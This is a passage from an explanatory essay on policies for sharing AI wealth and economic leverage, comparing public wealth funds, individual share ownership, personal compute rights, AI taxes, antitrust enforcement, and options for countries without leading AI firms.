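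| Shares in people's own names | Dividends and sales of shares | Each holder | Their votes and savings | Government, or buyers who offer a low price |
| Publicly owned compute | Fees from users | Public agency | Nothing individually; the agency can refuse service | Government or whoever runs the data center |
| Personal rights to compute | Rent from users | Each citizen | Their part of the computing power | Government or whoever can override the controls |

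Only the last arrangement gives each person something that production directly needs.

### A public wealth fund

Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion a year in profit and a public fund owns 10% of them. Its share is $100 billion, or about $370 a year for each of 270 million American adults. If the companies pay out only 40% of their profits and reinvest the rest, the fund can distribute about $148 per adult without selling shares. For the fund to pay each adult $12,000 a year, the companies would have to pay out about $32 trillion in annual profits, roughly what the US economy now produces in a year.

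A fund that buys its shares at the market price pays for the profits that other investors already expect. A fund redistributes wealth only if taxes on richer people pay for the shares or companies hand them over for less than they are worth. Buying early still provides insurance, because the shares will gain value if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect.

Norway's finance ministry sets investment limits for the country's fund, and a separate arm of the central bank chooses the investments. The fund invests only abroad and can't own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. As a guideline, the government spends about 3% of the fund's value a year, and the money goes into the national budget, not to individuals. These rules make it harder for politicians to use the fund to reward friends at home, but they depend on the honest institutions that Norway had before it found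 oil.

They also limit the fund's power over companies. In November 2025, the fund voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote. That same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules for selling shares on ethical grounds while it reviewed them. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest technology companies. A fund that relies on these companies for its returns may be reluctant to threaten them.

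Alaska pays dividends directly to its residents from a state fund. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the fund, and the first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs approval in the budget each year, like other spending.

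The dividend has since competed with schools and other services for state money, partly because Alaska has no personal income tax. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising larger dividends, then cut the state university's funding deeply. Residents got $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, but only $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first dividend.

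Alaska's dividend survived partly because it was popular. In a 1999 referendum, about 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But Alaskans can't withhold anything from the fund when the legislature cuts their payment. They can only vote, and many also want the services the money could fund instead.

In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies to study in case AI disrupts the economy quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. Neither company committed to handing over shares.

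A voluntary promise can also change before anyone collects on it. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The exchange may prove to be a good one, but the people the nonprofit was meant to benefit had no vote on it.

### Shares in people's own names

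A legislature can cut a dividend more easily than it can seize shares from millions of people. The United States already has a small program that gives people investments of their own. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028 and invests it in funds that track the US stock market. At a return of 7% a year, that becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Families can add money, so children of richer parents will probably have much larger accounts.

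If people can sell their individual shares, a few buyers can end up owning most of them. In 1992, Russia began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash or doubted the vouchers were worth anything, so they sold them cheaply to managers and investors. People who had just lost their wages to AI would have a similar reason to sell.

A ban on sales can prevent this. In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Native land claims partly by creating corporations and giving Alaska Natives shares in them. The law prohibited selling the shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. But under such a ban, a family can't sell its shares to pay for an emergency or a house.

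Governments can still take assets that people hold in their own names. In late 2010, Hungary's government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts that they would stop earning a state pension unless they moved their savings to the state, and nearly all of them did. Individual ownership may offer even less protection to people who have lost their economic leverage, since the Hungarian savers still had jobs and votes.

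### Compute that people can switch off

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving everyone a slice of computing power that they could use, sell or donate. A 2025 proposal goes further and would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of compute that only they could activate or rent out. It aims to share power as well as wealth, because a government could later stop payments if people received only money. If enough people refused to activate their portions, AI production would fall, much as production falls now when workers strike.

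The effect could be large even if AI did almost all work. In the planning and building economy with 990 units of compute, a general strike by workers reduces output by 1%. If citizens controlled a fifth of the compute and withheld it, output would fall by about 20%. But if they had received a fixed 18 units when the total was 90, withholding them would reduce output by less than 2%. The right therefore has to cover a fraction of all new compute, or it will lose its value as leverage just as labor did.

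Such a right wouldn't necessarily bring in much money. In March 2026, the world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to about one Nvidia H100 chip for every 400 people. If each chip rented for $2 an hour around the clock, an equal share would earn each person about $44 a year, before electricity and other costs.

A compute strike would also be as hard to organize as any other, because each person would gain by letting others strike instead. Most people would probably let a broker rent out their compute, so a few brokers might end up with the bargaining power. One solution would be to make each key expire unless its owner renewed it every month. People could then strike by doing nothing, but many would lose rent because they forgot to renew.

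Leicht's more basic objection is that if the owners of distributed compute have no other leverage, someone can take it from them. The chips would sit in guarded data centers, and whoever ran the centers might bypass the owners' keys. A government could also order people to hand over their keys. In 1933, the United States ordered people to sell it most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce, and the next year it raised the official price to $35.

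This objection is decisive if the government already controls the data centers and has police who will enforce any order. It is weaker while courts and elections still work. Seizing everyone's compute is more conspicuous than trimming a dividend, and people could switch off their portions as soon as a legislature began to debate a seizure. That threat is credible only if the keys are built into the chips before people lose their other leverage, and if several independent groups can verify that nobody can override them.

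### Taxes on AI

Tax revenue could pay for cash transfers or buy shares for a fund. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends relying mainly on consumption taxes as revenue from wage taxes shrinks, while people still buy most of what the economy produces. People who live on dividends pay these taxes, as do those who live on wages.

They also favor taxing profits above the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Suppose two data centers would cost $100 million each, and investors need at least $8 million a year from each to build it. One would earn $30 million a year and the other $9 million. A 50% tax on all profits would leave the second with $4.5 million, so nobody would build it. A 50% tax on profits above $8 million would take $11 million from the first and $0.5 million from the second, and both would still be worth building. In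 practice, it is hard to tell how much of a high profit is fair compensation for the risk of failure.

A tax on owning compute or robots discourages investment, as the tax on all profits does. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly save it for a later stage, when AI systems own much of the economy and use its output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that output because people wouldn't be consuming it.

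The government would then have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year and how much to let grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital is worth 100 and grows to 120 in a year, people receive 4.8 and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing. If people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, the best rate in one example is about 11%, which gives them 13.2.

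The model assumes that a government can collect this tax from AI systems that produce nearly everything. Collecting it may be the hardest part, since the government's officials and police might depend on the same systems. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a government could collect a token tax like the one the Economic Policy Institute discussed. If a customer's use costs $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company pays the government $0.10. The cloud company running the model would check the number of tokens used. If that failed, the government would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from the inside. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers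 of tokens, so each family of models would need its own rate. People who run models on their own computers would be hard to tax.

The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. If American consumers spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, or about $74 per adult. But an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be using AI to provide insurance. So this version would do little to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers, which is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing automation.

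American legislators have made broader proposals. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly called for AI companies to pay into a fund that would support workers and infrastructure. The next month, a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, but Congress has enacted neither proposal.

### Competition between AI companies

Competition between AI companies limits their owners' power, even if no one else gains a share. A company that sells the only medical AI system can threaten to cut off a hospital that refuses its terms, but if ten similar systems are available, the hospital can switch. Carvalho warns that dominant AI companies could even threaten whole countries by denying them access, a kind of strike by capital. Rival suppliers make that threat much weaker, unless they act together.

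Carvalho wants regulators to return to the purpose of the 1890 Sherman Act, the first federal US antitrust law, which aimed to keep concentrated economic power from threatening democracy. Regulators would consider who controls companies as well as each company's share of its own market. For example, someone who owns 51% of a $100 billion company could use it to buy 51% of ten smaller companies, each of which buys 51% of ten more. If each layer is worth $100 billion in total, that person controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

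Breaking up such networks could slow innovation if it also prevented successful companies from growing. Carvalho expects lobbying by the AI sector to be a bigger obstacle than finding the right balance. Governments could begin with measures that don't require a breakup, such as blocking mergers between leading AI companies and making it easy for customers to move their data.

More competition would help consumers but shrink the profits available for sharing. Suppose an AI service costs $20 to provide. A monopoly sells it for $100, while competing companies sell it for $25. The customer saves $75, but a public fund with a 10% stake gets $0.50 per sale instead of $8. Someone with no income can't afford the service at either price, so competition works best alongside a source of income for people who can't earn wages. Competition also wouldn't give workers back the ability to strike, because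 competing companies could all stop hiring people.

### Countries that own little AI

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own, so much of the profit from automating their workers' jobs would go abroad. An American wealth fund would pay Americans, and Leicht points out that existing institutions have no way to share AI income internationally.

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting token taxes where people use AI, regardless of where the model runs. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services, so they could collect an AI tax similarly. But the tax might not raise much. If consumers in a country of 50 million people spent $5 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10% tax would raise $10 per person a year.

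Stronger countries may also object. In June 2025, Canada dropped a 3% tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Countries that tax AI together would be harder to pressure, since losing all of them as customers would hurt an AI company more than losing one.

Carvalho recommends that democracies build their own AI systems, partly to protect their tax revenue and partly so that other countries can't cut off their access to AI. Denmark, for example, has built an AI supercomputer called Gefion. It runs on Nvidia chips, so it reduces Denmark's dependence on foreign AI models but not on foreign hardware. Smaller or poorer countries could share the cost of a system, though each would then need a guarantee that the others couldn't block its access.

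Buying shares in foreign AI companies is cheaper than trying to compete with them, and even a small country can do it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies abroad. But a country that lived on foreign AI profits could lose them in a dispute with the countries where the companies are based. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A country exposed to this risk would have reason to spread its investments across rival powers and keep some computing capacity at home.
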